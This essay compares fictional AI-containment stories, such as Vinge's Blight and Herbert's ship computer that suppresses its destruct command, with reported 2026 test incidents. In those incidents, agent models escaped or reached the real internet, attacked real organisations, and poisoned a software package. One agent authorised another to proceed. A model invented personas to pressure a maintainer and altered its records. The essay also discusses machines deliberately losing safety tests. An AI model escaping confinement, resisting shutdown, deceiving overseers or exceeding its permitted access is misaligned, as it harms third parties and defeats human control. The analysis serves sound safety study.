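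Bickel finally tries to copy the pattern of his mind onto the computer. The computer remarks that the universe has no centre and shuts itself off. Raja Flattery, the crew's chaplain and psychiatrist, has known the purpose of the voyage all along and has orders to destroy the ship if the result looks too dangerous. He presses a hidden button. The research capsule departs, and everyone on board should be dead within ten minutes.

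Instead, the destruct command wakes the computer. According to O'Reilly, it was already aware, but the possibility of dying gave it a sense of being a separate individual. It suppresses the command, carries the ship to Tau Ceti almost instantly and makes a planet there habitable. Then it tells the crew to decide how they will worship it. In an excerpt from the sequel, *The Jesus Incident*, on the Baen Books site, Flattery remembers that the crew could never satisfy this demand.

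The machine can cross interstellar space in an instant, so distance offers no protection, and the kill switch turns out to be the last component the machine needed. The planners get an incomplete report because the capsule leaves before the computer wakes, carrying a record of everything the crew tried except the step that worked.

The crew is partly responsible for the computer's demand for worship. O'Reilly traces the demand to Bickel, whose copied mind included a wish for a protector, and to Flattery, who had set up equipment to monitor the others. Through a feedback loop, that equipment also passed Flattery's anguished prayers to the computer, giving it another source of information.

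### What the tests could have shown

Kim asks Dyer why they would go out of their way to create an enemy and then make bombs for it to throw at them. This is the most awkward question about the Janus experiment, and Dyer can only answer that they won't know what such a machine would do unless they try.

A better answer is that the planners assume TITAN might develop a will to survive, and are testing whether people could still switch it off. Similarly, an engineer who sets fire to a wall in a laboratory learns how long the wall will stand, not how often buildings burn. The test is therefore not undermined by the fact that Kim's group created the instinct. But for the same reason, Spartacus is not evidence that intelligent machines turn on people by themselves.

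The provocation is also a problem, because it gives Spartacus progressively harder practice in defeating human beings. The planners say that switching parts of Spartacus off imitates ordinary events on Earth, such as power cuts, which a machine with a survival drive might take for threats. But unlike power cuts, the garrison's methods become more ingenious each time. The garrison first works through the switching system, then breaks the line by hand, and finally brings weapons. Spartacus may therefore become a more dangerous opponent than TITAN would ever have been.

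On the other hand, TITAN would have a whole planet's computers and many years in which to learn, so the experiment also understates the danger. A single run cannot show whether this error is larger than the exaggeration caused by the garrison's attacks. A second station with the same software and no attacks would have helped, since the garrison could not have caused any hostility there, but Hogan's planners have only Janus.

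Herbert's planners make the more serious mistake of not realising that their safeguard is part of the experiment. They treat the destruct command as a way to end the test from outside, but to the computer it is another event in the test, and the most important one so far. The command worked on the fifth ship, even though the vessel had just done something no engineer could explain. That success was evidence about the fifth ship's machine, but it was not a good reason to trust the command against a machine that had come closer to full consciousness.

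Hogan's characters run into the same difficulty in the laboratory, when Wescott beats a single computer and everyone realizes that this doesn't show anyone could beat a network. Krantz carefully claims only that people will be safe for "quite a few years to come" if Spartacus fails to protect itself. Even that may be too optimistic, because the rounds of the experiment depend on sudden insights by Spartacus, such as the idea that damage has a cause somewhere in physical space, or that someone must come to that place to inflict it. If Spartacus got as far as repairing the bypass and no further, it would look safe, but nobody could tell from its behaviour whether the next insight was a day or ten years away.

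A quiet result on Janus would therefore have been hard to interpret. Wescott would have called it proof that he was right, but it might equally have meant that the crew had stopped too soon, or that Spartacus had understood the situation and chosen to lose. A machine would have good reason to lose if it knew that its makers would give a similar machine control of the Earth once they had beaten it. In Leinster's 1946 story, the repairman similarly wonders whether Joe hid its peculiarity to pass the factory's tests.

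Hogan's planners have some protection against this because Spartacus doesn't know that it is in an experiment. It resists in earnest, so its failures would be real. But it would be difficult to keep the experiment secret from a machine that monitors every point in the complex and gets better at working out causes. As Spartacus becomes more capable, its makers would have less reason to trust a victory over it. They could still trust a defeat, since one machine getting past every practicable safeguard is enough to show that it can happen.

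## How does the confined machine get out?

Unlike Hogan's and Herbert's planners, most fictional keepers believe the machine is safely confined, so the novelist has to explain how it gets past them. Vernor Vinge's researchers build the way out by following instructions they don't understand. Dean Koontz's computer pleads for release, and Daniel H. Wilson's defeats the laboratory holding it. Vinge also argued in an essay that no confinement could hold a fast enough mind. Since the summer of 2026, AI companies and a government institute have reported that real models reached outside systems during testing.

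### Following the recipe

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (Vinge, 1992) opens at an archive that has lain beneath an airless planet for about five billion years, lost to every network. A small group of "archaeologist programmers" from a civilisation called Straum has come to read it, bringing families and a school. They expect to stay one to five years and want to find out where the archive came from, learn a few profitable secrets and then sell its location.

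The researchers who open the archive in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* use their own computers, which they trust, and keep the site off any outside network. They fear that one of the Powers, the superhuman minds of Vinge's galaxy, might use a link to steal what they have found. Like the fortress around Colossus, the isolation guards against outsiders. Nobody is much afraid of the archive itself, because it is a store of data with no working machinery of its own.

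The archive contains what Vinge calls recipes. The researchers follow some of them to build data structures and then a local network faster than anything at home, and they follow others to extend and modify the network. After a year, the computers they brought are only front ends to machines built from the recipes. A recipe does nothing in an archive, but someone who follows it builds a working machine, perhaps without knowing what it is for. An early reader asked Vinge to change "recipes" to "instructions". His answer was "NO", according to his working notes, which an annotated edition prints beside the text.

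By this time the network has become superhuman, "almost without the humans realizing". The new Power, which the rest of the novel calls the Blight, can deceive the researchers through every camera and every message from home. It has also made use of their caution. Early on, the archive suggested doing without supply ships as a safety precaution. None has come for six months, so there are only two ships on the landing field when the researchers need to leave.

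Some of the humans do suspect the Power. They put their children into cold sleep aboard a container ship, describe this in their plans as preparations for departure, and secretly refit an armed frigate. The Power sees most of this and lets them carry on, because it is not quite ready and they are still of some use. Then it checks an old human database and finds that somebody loaded a data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. The container probably holds whatever destroyed the Power the last time it lived. The Power missed it because its ancient enemy had put blind spots in its mind.

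The frigate's crew know that any communication with the Power would be fatal, so they refuse its signals and shut down most of the ship's sensors. The Power's only weapon is a communications laser, too weak at that distance to melt steel. It sweeps the beam across the hull until it finds a sensor that reports faults in the star drive, which the crew had to leave on because the ship could not jump without it. The sensor responds to the light, which gives the Power a way into the ship's software.

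In Vinge's scene, the Power gets into the frigate through a back door that it installed when it took over the humans' equipment on the ground, so the scene doesn't show that a clever enough mind can get in through anything. Without that earlier sabotage, the laser might have caused nothing worse than a false fault report. Even with the back door, the Power doesn't capture the ship. The drive is already committed to the jump, no software can stop it, and the frigate explodes. The container ship, which the Power hardly notices, gets away. Vinge wrote in a note that some readers may find the scene inconsistent with the later failure of the Blight's fleet to take over the heroes' ship.

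The Power then leaves the planet over minutes and hours by building its own communications systems and ships, with nobody left who could object. The important step came long before, when the humans gave a set of stored designs the hardware it needed.

Vinge's researchers could have read the archive without following its recipes, or built only what they understood. Either policy would have meant giving up much of the profit, since people travel that far for knowledge they could not have worked out at home. Memeframe faces the same tradeoff with Higgins's designs in *Beatless*. Vinge is less convincing about how the network outgrew the team without anyone noticing. The researchers have heard of other races that came to harm by taking the same risk, yet they seem to have no test for when their network has become more capable than they are.

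### The machine that asks and the machine that doesn't

In Koontz's *Demon Seed* (1973, rewritten in 1997), an experimental thinking computer named Proteus badly wants to be let out. It gets into the computer that runs the automated house of a wealthy recluse named Susan, locks her in, and tries to make her bear a child whose body its mind can occupy. Proteus controls the doors, so it doesn't need to persuade a gatekeeper to consent to any of this.

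In the 1997 version of *Demon Seed*, Proteus tells the story afterward as a plea to the people who now decide its fate. It says that it loved Susan and meant well, but its case weakens as it talks, because each explanation gives them another reason to keep it confined.

In Donald Cammell's 1977 film of the book, Proteus first asks its designer, Alex Harris, for a terminal through which it can study human beings. Harris sensibly refuses it the terminals in his laboratory but forgets an unused one in the basement of his own house, where his estranged wife is living. Proteus finds it. Harris's oversight has much the same effect as the frigate's fault sensor.

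Machines in other novels have more success with requests. Colossus asks for a line to Guardian and gets it, and Wintermute hires burglars. Each offers people something they already want, better defence in the first case and a repaired nervous system in the second, so neither needs an irresistible argument. This makes persuasion one of the more believable routes in the fiction, since the novelist doesn't have to write a speech that nobody could resist.

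In Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011), the machine escapes almost at once. Wilson has a doctorate in robotics and carefully describes how his robots move and fight, but he is much less interested in how their leader gets out. Nicholas Wasserman, a scientist in an underground laboratory, has been creating and destroying versions of an artificial mind. The latest, Archos, talks to him in a child's voice. When Wasserman decides to destroy it too, he finds that Archos has already taken control of the laboratory, and it kills him. The book is mainly about the war between robots and people that follows.

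Wilson needs Archos outside and only sketches how it gets there, so readers learn very little from this escape about how confinement fails. But Wasserman makes the same mistake as Herbert's planners, trusting a shutdown method because it worked on earlier versions of the machine.

### Vinge's argument against confinement

The year after *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge, who also taught mathematics and computer science, made a general argument against confinement in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, thought that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

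He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The archive in the novel gives this kind of advice when it recommends doing without supply ships.

The arithmetic is only multiplication. If a mind runs *k* times faster than its keepers, then a time *t* on their clocks gives it *k* × *t* of thinking. With *k* at one million:

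| Time for the keepers | Time for the machine |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | about 1.9 years |
| 8 hours | about 910 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |

A keeper who spends a minute reading an answer and typing a reply therefore gives the prisoner nearly two years to prepare its next message. The prisoner has centuries to think about its keepers if they go home for the night to consider a request.

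The escape depends on the machine's speed, its patience, its wish to leave, and keepers who act on what it tells them. Without great speed, the machine loses most of its advantage. If it thinks only ten times faster than its keepers, a night's delay gives it a little over three days of thinking. Careful people could cope with that, especially if there were many of them.

A machine that thinks a million times faster than its keeper gets about two years of thinking for each minute of the keeper's time. But it receives only the data the keeper sends in that minute, and experiments in the outside world take as long as they always did. Two years of thought would help a great deal in chess, where everything relevant is on the board, but much less in deceiving a stranger, which depends on facts about that stranger. Vinge himself called a very fast human-level mind only "weakly superhuman", and doubted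 that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

The machine also has to keep functioning long enough to escape. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks is more than 57,000 years at this speed, so he was imagining a very durable mind. A mind that stopped functioning after ten years alone would last about five minutes of outside time.

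Keepers who never act on the machine's advice cannot be tricked into releasing it, but they also get no use from it. A compromise is to accept only answers they can check themselves, such as a mathematical proof, and to refuse any design whose effects they cannot trace. This would block most of the escape route Vinge describes, but it would also give up much of the machine's value. Vinge expected competition to undermine a similar compromise, in which the makers build strict rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able, which would give an advantage to rivals who left them out. A laboratory that refuses its machine's best ideas because it cannot check them faces the same pressure.

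Vinge's argument assumes that the machine wants to leave. The assumption is easy to miss because he asks readers to imagine themselves in the locked house, and any of us would want to get out. A machine without that wish could spend 2,700 years on a question and produce a better answer with no escape plot hidden in it. It might still leave to get something it needed for another purpose. The events of 2026 bear more on the assumption that the machine wants to leave than on the others.

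### Models outside their tests in 2026

The incidents all happened during cybersecurity tests. Testers give an AI model a computer system to break into, usually a simulated one, and ask it to retrieve a hidden piece of information called a flag. The model works as an agent, taking many steps without a person approving each one. To find out how capable the model is, testers switch off some of the safeguards used in the public versions.

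#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's models escaped by breaking through a barrier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test machines had no internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that did. In July, the agents found unknown flaws in that service and got out through them. They went on to enter the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took control of part of OpenAI's research network. Like the sensor on Vinge's frigate, the service was an opening that its owners had a good reason to leave.

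The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. When agents got stuck on these, they usually tried riskier and riskier approaches instead of giving up. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said they had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to obtain the flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they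 had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work separately, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. One agent hesitated, writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. In novels, the machine usually persuades a human gatekeeper, whereas here one AI model authorised another, though neither had the authority to act. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

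OpenAI gives several causes. Its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, the tasks offered no safe way to give up, and the company had not applied to these tests the monitoring that it used elsewhere. Some staff had also seen warning signs. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board and getting internet access that it should not have had, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. The company had much of the evidence but failed to put it together, and the researchers in Vinge's prologue are similarly slow to understand their network.

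#### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, they were connected to the real internet and did not have to break out.

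In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful package into a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Its motive was very different from that of Vinge's prisoner.

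Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between July and September. At first it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a system acts on aims or dispositions its makers did not intend. It said the models had reasonably believed the real internet was part of the exercise. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed. It now identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

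The second explanation has better evidence. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the information it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, because the research model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of them.

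#### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its *Incident Report* says that no model escaped from its secure test environment. In 10 of 122 runs, however, models went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took such actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it.

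In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then invented several people online to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. This is the closest the real events come to the persuasion stories, because a machine lied to a human gatekeeper. AISI does not find the refusal very comforting, and points out that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

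AISI attributes the behaviour to a persistent agent, a very hard task, open internet access and the absence of test-specific monitoring. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent think it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had all the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

A follow-up study tested whether the model had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to sixteen pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack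 would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models compared also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, Järviniemi and colleagues saw a clear gap between words and actions in just three models, all Anthropic's. Still, the result suggests an odd kind of escape that the novels do not have. Vinge's Power and Koontz's Proteus know exactly what confines them and whether they are still inside it, whereas Mythos 5 could state the facts correctly when asked and then work as though they made no difference.

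| Tests | Intended internet access | How the models got online | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None, apart from a service for installing software | They broke through that service | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own models |
| Anthropic | None | The test machines had a connection by mistake | Anthropic searched its old test runs |
| UK AISI | Open | The testers allowed it | A security alert flagged unusual traffic |

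The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also mentions that Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have disclosed unwanted agent behaviour.

#### What the models were not doing

None of the accounts describes an AI system planning to free itself. Anthropic reported in July that no model in its first three incidents had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape the test environment. In September, after assessing all four incidents, it reported finding no goals beyond the assigned task. AISI says that its agent acted to complete the exercise. Some of OpenAI's agents did stop working on their own tasks and began to collect passwords and access for the group. This is the closest any of the accounts comes to an independent purpose, but the group was collecting them to beat the test. Once the models had reached the open internet,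 they used it to look for ways to pass.

There was some deception, however. When somebody publicly challenged the code that Mythos 5 had submitted in AISI's test, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. OpenAI's agents looked into altering the records of what they had done, although the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but that finding covers only those four.

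The evidence against a hidden wish to escape is fairly good, because investigators could read the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as see their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that this evidence has limits, since models do not always write down everything that influences them. The models in these tests were also told to break into computers, with safeguards switched off, so the results provide little evidence about how often a model would do such things in ordinary use.

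These incidents do bear on Vinge's argument. Anthropic's involved runs of 10 to 34 hours, far short of the thousands of years Vinge allowed his prisoner, and nobody had to act on a model's helpful advice. The models also had no wish to leave. OpenAI's barrier failed anyway, because its agents had an assignment they could not complete inside it and very little inclination to stop.

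## What does access to the world's knowledge do to the machine?

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 had already learned a great deal about attacking computers in training. Fictional machines usually start out ignorant and read during the plot, so a novelist can show what the reading changes. In some novels, it gives the machine power over its keepers. In others, it teaches the machine how to live among people or leaves it wanting nothing more to do with them.

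### A cable nobody cut

Vernor Vinge first took up the subject in his last year of high school, thirty years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that he meant to write about the first human with a direct link to a computer, with experiments on chimpanzees as background. His younger sister found everything in the plot dull except the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, became the hero of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966).

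Norman lives in the Labyrinth, four cubic miles of secret tunnels under two mining towns in northern Michigan, where hidden doors open only to spoken codes. Surgeons have made him able to talk. His mind combines his own brain with an optical computer in a distant tunnel, and the two exchange more than a billion bits a second through solid rock. To program that computer, the mathematician William Dunbar had to connect it to Files, a databank that holds everything the US government knows, secret or not, and nobody disconnected it afterwards.

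Norman would rather read science fiction than study history, yet he gets straight A's for six weeks, and Dunbar becomes suspicious. General Alvin Pederson, who commands the Labyrinth, has also noticed that Files is sending out far more data than usual. It used to supply about 10¹⁰ bits a day to all the agencies that consult it. Within ten days the figure passed 10¹², then it reached 10¹⁴, and most of the technicians blamed a mechanical error. Altogether, almost 10¹⁵ bits have gone out, the entire contents of Files, which would have taken about 270 years at the old rate.

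Pederson orders his men to cut the cable. This would have solved the problem six weeks earlier, but Norman's computer now has its own copy of what it has read, and cutting a connection only prevents further reading.

The copy includes the door codes, so Norman can walk out of what Pederson calls the most secure post in America. While he still had access, he also deleted his computer's location from Files. The only blueprints of the Labyrinth are in Files too, so a search on foot could take years.

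Norman is happy in his room with his books until he reads that the penalty for unauthorised use of top-secret material is death. He has already memorised all of that material, so he runs away. Dunbar protests that Norman is as loyal as a child, and that the project was going to give him large amounts of data anyway. General Pederson replies that if nobody is to blame for a situation, people have lost control of it. Pederson has the stronger argument, although his own government's secrecy rules made a curious pupil flee.

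Vinge is unusually careful to show what a perfect memory can't do. At one hidden door, Norman tries to recall the password and instead recalls a mathematical report on passwords. He steals a light aircraft and remembers its manual, including the warning against climbing too steeply at low speed, but when he sees a fence ahead he pulls back hard and crashes into a pond. Dunbar explains that Norman could recall a car's year and make in a tenth of a second but would have to work up to differential equations like anyone else. Even so, he might get from algebra well into calculus in a couple of hours.

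In his best moment, Norman infers from the characters of the Soviet leaders that their spy network cannot be as feeble as American intelligence believes. He goes to the flat of the only known Soviet agent in the area, a hopeless one, and recognises a visitor there as an employee of the nearby air base whom nobody suspected. Norman has a whole government's personnel records to help him, whereas Dick's Vulcan 3 works out a hidden revolt from general principles.

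Norman learns the facts about the spies from files, but he takes his plan for dealing with them from adventure stories, and it is a bad one. In these stories, a hero in trouble pretends to join the villains and exposes them later, so Norman offers the spies his services in exchange for a way into Canada. Vinge writes that "fiction was vaporized by reality" when the real spy speaks and Norman sees that these men will take his secrets or kill him.

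He escapes again when soldiers arrive, but his mind starts to break down as he runs along a pier. Dunbar has already explained that beyond about fifteen miles, the delay between Norman's brain and his computer would wreck the coordination between them. The physics is doubtful. A signal at the speed of light covers fifteen miles in about 80 microseconds, far less time than a nerve impulse lasts, so a real chimpanzee would hardly notice. But Vinge uses the limit well, because Norman could have worked it out from information he already had and never thought to ask. Pederson admits that the capture was mostly luck and expects that Norman would have thought of the question given more time.

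The general wants to end the project before anyone tries it on a human. Then an aide reports that the Soviet Union has wired a dog to a computer and that one of its leaders intends to be next. Pederson concludes that the United States must do this to a human first.

### Learning what the words are about

Norman grew up with teachers, so he knew what most words meant when he found the databank. A program that begins with only text has a harder task, which is the subject of *Exegesis* (1997) by Astro Teller, then a doctoral student in artificial intelligence. According to Publishers Weekly's *Exegesis*, the program, Edgar, starts as a web crawler, which follows links and collects pages. Alice Lu, a Stanford graduate student, has worked on it for three years when a few minor modifications make it curious and apparently self-aware. In January 2000 it e-mails her, and the novel consists almost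 entirely of their correspondence.

An exegesis is a critical interpretation of a text. In Stanford Magazine's *Creating a Virtual Frankenstein*, Teller explains that Edgar has no senses and can only take texts and interpret them. This limitation is also the source of the comedy. When Alice writes that she would sell her soul if there were any buyers, Edgar asks about the market price and whether her soul is in mint condition. These questions would be sensible if she were selling a collectible. Edgar has evidently read a lot about buying and selling, but that reading doesn't explain why a tired student would make such an offer.

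Mitchell, who reviewed the novel for Spike Magazine, notes that fictional AIs tend to be either killers or contented servants, and that Edgar is neither. It is bewildered by people and asks Alice many questions about their existence and its own. Hungry for information, it also reads without regard to permission and gets into secret government computers, which a summary of the 1999 edition of Teller's *Exegesis* identifies as databanks of the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The authorities capture and imprison Edgar because of what it has been reading, and Alice tries to free it. In most containment-failure stories, by contrast, people confine the machine before it learns.

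Teller is much less interested in how Edgar gets loose. The A.V. Club's *Astro Teller* praises the book for never getting bogged down in the mechanics of the program's escape to the internet. This helps the pace, but it means readers cannot tell whether Edgar's learning helped it get out or whether any curious crawler could have done the same.

Alice might have taught Edgar to behave better. Astro Teller says that his grandfather Edward Teller, the physicist best known for the hydrogen bomb, helped him think about what scientists owe the world for their inventions. Astro Teller came to believe that inventors are not responsible for every future use of an invention but must educate people about what it is and how to deal with it safely. Alice fails to do this. SF Encyclopedia's *Teller, Astro* describes her as seeking credit and intellectual property rights. Edgar rejects the property claim: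 "A parent does not own the child it creates." The entry also likens the pair to Frankenstein and his monster, though Alice and Edgar get on better.

The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer thinks stories like these skip the hardest step. In his lecture *AI and Sci-Fi* (Sawyer, 2012), he quotes a passage from Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* in which the program reads three newspapers a day along with Shakespeare, Conan Doyle and Wodehouse. He asks how the program comprehends even one word of English. His WWW trilogy (*Wake*, *Watch* and *Wonder*, 2009–2011) is partly an answer. In it, a mind called Webmind arises in the internet's infrastructure, surrounded by the world's knowledge but unable to perceive any of it.

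Webmind's teacher is Caitlin Decter, a blind teenager whose new implant lets her see the structure of the Web before she can see the world. Sawyer modelled the pair on Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and her teacher Annie Sullivan. Caitlin and Webmind have to build a common basis for understanding before Webmind can use Wikipedia, the free books of Project Gutenberg, and Cyc, a database of everyday facts written so that a computer can reason with them.

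In 2012 Sawyer's objection looked very strong. Language models have since learned to use English without a teacher like Caitlin, by training on enormous amounts of text to predict how it continues. People still argue over how much these models understand, but P-1's reading now seems less absurd than Sawyer made it sound. Ryan's real omission was an explanation of how the program learned.

### An argument for good behaviour

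Sawyer wrote the trilogy because he was frustrated that films and television offered only three outcomes, in which machines eliminate people, enslave them or absorb them. He wanted a plausible fourth in which people meet a greater intelligence and keep their freedom. But in the books, a secret division of the NSA, the Web Activity Threat Containment Headquarters, decides that Webmind is dangerous and must be destroyed. After the first attempts fail, the Pentagon recruits skilled hackers to destroy it.

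In the last volume, Webmind addresses the United Nations and explains why it is on humanity's side. People evolved competing for scarce food, but Webmind grew up among data, where a million people can have the same document without anyone losing it, so it says that cooperation comes naturally. It also needs people to generate electricity and repair equipment, and would die soon after they did. Without people it would also be lonely, because it has searched astronomers' survey data for alien minds and found none. Even if it found one, it could hardly bear to wait years for a reply from another star, since delays of a few seconds in talking to humans already annoy it.

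The point about electricity is the most persuasive, but it holds only as long as machines cannot run a power station. In the film of *Colossus*, the computer has its own reactor, so it has no such reason to be kind. The point about data is weaker, because Webmind itself runs on processors and power, which are as scarce as food, and some documents, like the door codes in the Labyrinth, are valuable only while few people have them. Loneliness gives Webmind a reason to keep people around, but not to let them do as they like.

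In the speech, Webmind gives Caitlin little credit for its good conduct. She taught it to understand people, but it traces its conduct to the place where it formed and to what it needs. A hostile Webmind with the same education could have made the same speech, and probably would have, since understanding an audience is as useful to a liar as to a friend. The delegates therefore have to judge Webmind by what it does. Sawyer's trilogy makes a stronger case that a machine needs teaching to understand than that teaching will make it good.

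### When the reader has had enough

In Richard Powers's *Galatea 2.2* (1995), reading drives the machine to despair. The narrator, a novelist also called Richard Powers, returns to his old university for a year and cannot get past the first line of a new book. Philip Lentz, a sarcastic scientist, has bet his colleagues that he can build a computer whose commentary on a literary text would be indistinguishable from a human's. Lentz builds the machine and Powers teaches it. After several failures, they produce Helen, a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections) that can converse.

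Powers starts with great literature, moves on to current events and ends up telling Helen the story of his own life. From the news, Helen learns about the murder and rage that fill an ordinary day. It concludes that it does not belong in such a world and does not want to, asks Powers to see everything on its behalf, and shuts itself down.

Great literature also contains plenty of murder, so the subject cannot have been entirely new to Helen. One explanation for her reaction to the news is that in a tragedy, a writer arranges the deaths and gives the survivors a speech, whereas the news goes on in the same way the next morning. Norman has a milder version of this experience when he finds the government's worst secrets, which read to him like pieces of a nightmare in matter-of-fact language. But he runs only from the penalty for having read them, while Helen wants to leave the world.

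In a sense, Powers has been Helen's censor, since he chooses what to read aloud and leaves the newspapers until later. In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Dill keeps bad news from a computer to protect people from the machine. Powers's order of reading protects Helen herself for a while, but it also means that she already knows a lot of poetry when she learns the worst facts about the world.

The planners in Hogan's and Herbert's novels prepared for a machine that would refuse to be switched off. In *Galatea 2.2*, Helen shuts itself down, which nobody is prepared for. The novel leaves open whether Helen feels anything. If it doesn't, its exit could be a good imitation, because a network trained on novels would have learned how sensitive characters respond to cruelty. Either way, Powers loses his pupil. He then realises that he was the real subject of Lentz's experiment, which tested whether he could teach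 a machine.

Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, ranks novels, stories and films by how well they match the AI that people went on to build. Yu gives *Galatea 2.2* a score of 8.4 out of 10 for its account of how a system is made, because the network learns language badly at first and improves through experiment and teaching. The scores are one reader's judgement, but this one seems right. Most of the novel's contemporaries imagined that somebody would program a mind or that one would become conscious on its own.

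Norman, Webmind and Helen all read widely, with very different outcomes that depend largely on what each wanted beforehand. Norman wants to stay alive, so he uses what he knows to get out of the tunnels. Webmind wants company and learns to be good company. Helen seems to have wanted a place in the world that Powers had been describing.

### The copy and the wire

When Edgar or Webmind goes online, it gains knowledge and a way to act at once, so readers can't tell which mattered more. The physicist Max Tegmark separated the two in the opening story of his book *Life 3.0*, a story Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The Omegas, a secret team at a technology company, build an AI called Prometheus in a locked room with no internet connection. They give it a stored copy of much of the Web, including Wikipedia, the Library of Congress, Twitter and a large part of Facebook.

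Prometheus reads all of Wikipedia and a few million books on its first day, while rewriting itself at great speed. It can send messages and documents only to one computer, which the Omegas control. When they need to run its programs elsewhere, they use a simulated computer called Pandora's Box, stripped of everything a program could use to reach the outside. To transcribe speech, a program receives one audio file and returns one text file. The Omegas then erase the box's memory and reinstall the program, so the program can't learn from one job to the next.

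The Omegas also turn down computer games that would earn billions, because a game needs full use of the customer's machine and nobody on the team could be sure what else the code might do. They sell films instead, because people can understand a film. Prometheus watches a few hundred, reads the reviews and learns to predict how an audience will respond. Later the team refuses to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control, and instead passes Prometheus's research reports to human engineers who don't know where they come from.

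In the reprinted story, Prometheus never breaks out. The Omegas use its films to pay for everything else, and its inventions, news channels and political advice bring the planet under their control within a few years. Their precautions work against a program that might copy itself to another computer, but not against a series of videos that Prometheus has designed to change the viewer's mind, each leading to the next. Viewers can follow every minute of these videos without knowing what they are for. Memeframe has the same weakness with Higgins's designs in *Beatless*, except that the Omegas want their machine to change the world and are pleased with the result.

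The separation between knowledge and action becomes less clear about a year into the story, when the Omegas' news channels keep getting stories first because Prometheus finds them through "real-time monitoring of the Internet". Tegmark doesn't explain how a disconnected machine does this. The Omegas could copy new pages into the locked room and let nothing back out, which would still give Prometheus only knowledge. But if Prometheus could choose the pages, it would have to send requests out of the room, and a request to an outside computer is a small way of acting on that computer.

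Even a strictly one-way feed from today's internet lets Prometheus check its predictions, something it could not do with the stored copy alone. It can predict from old reviews how people will react to a film or a news story, then see whether it was right and do better next time. Because the Omegas publish whatever it produces, it can also try things out on the world and watch the results without an outgoing connection of its own.

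None of these arrangements would work on the machine in Stanisław Lem's "Lymphater's Formula" (1961). The mathematician Ammon Lymphater studies ants and wonders whether some creatures have knowledge they neither inherited nor learned. He builds a being, known only as "It", that instantly knows everything within its range of perception, which is growing fast. Cutting a cable or locking an archive would not keep knowledge from It. Lymphater learns from It that evolution produced human beings in order to produce It, and he destroys It. It knew he would and was not worried, because sooner or later somebody else would build It again.

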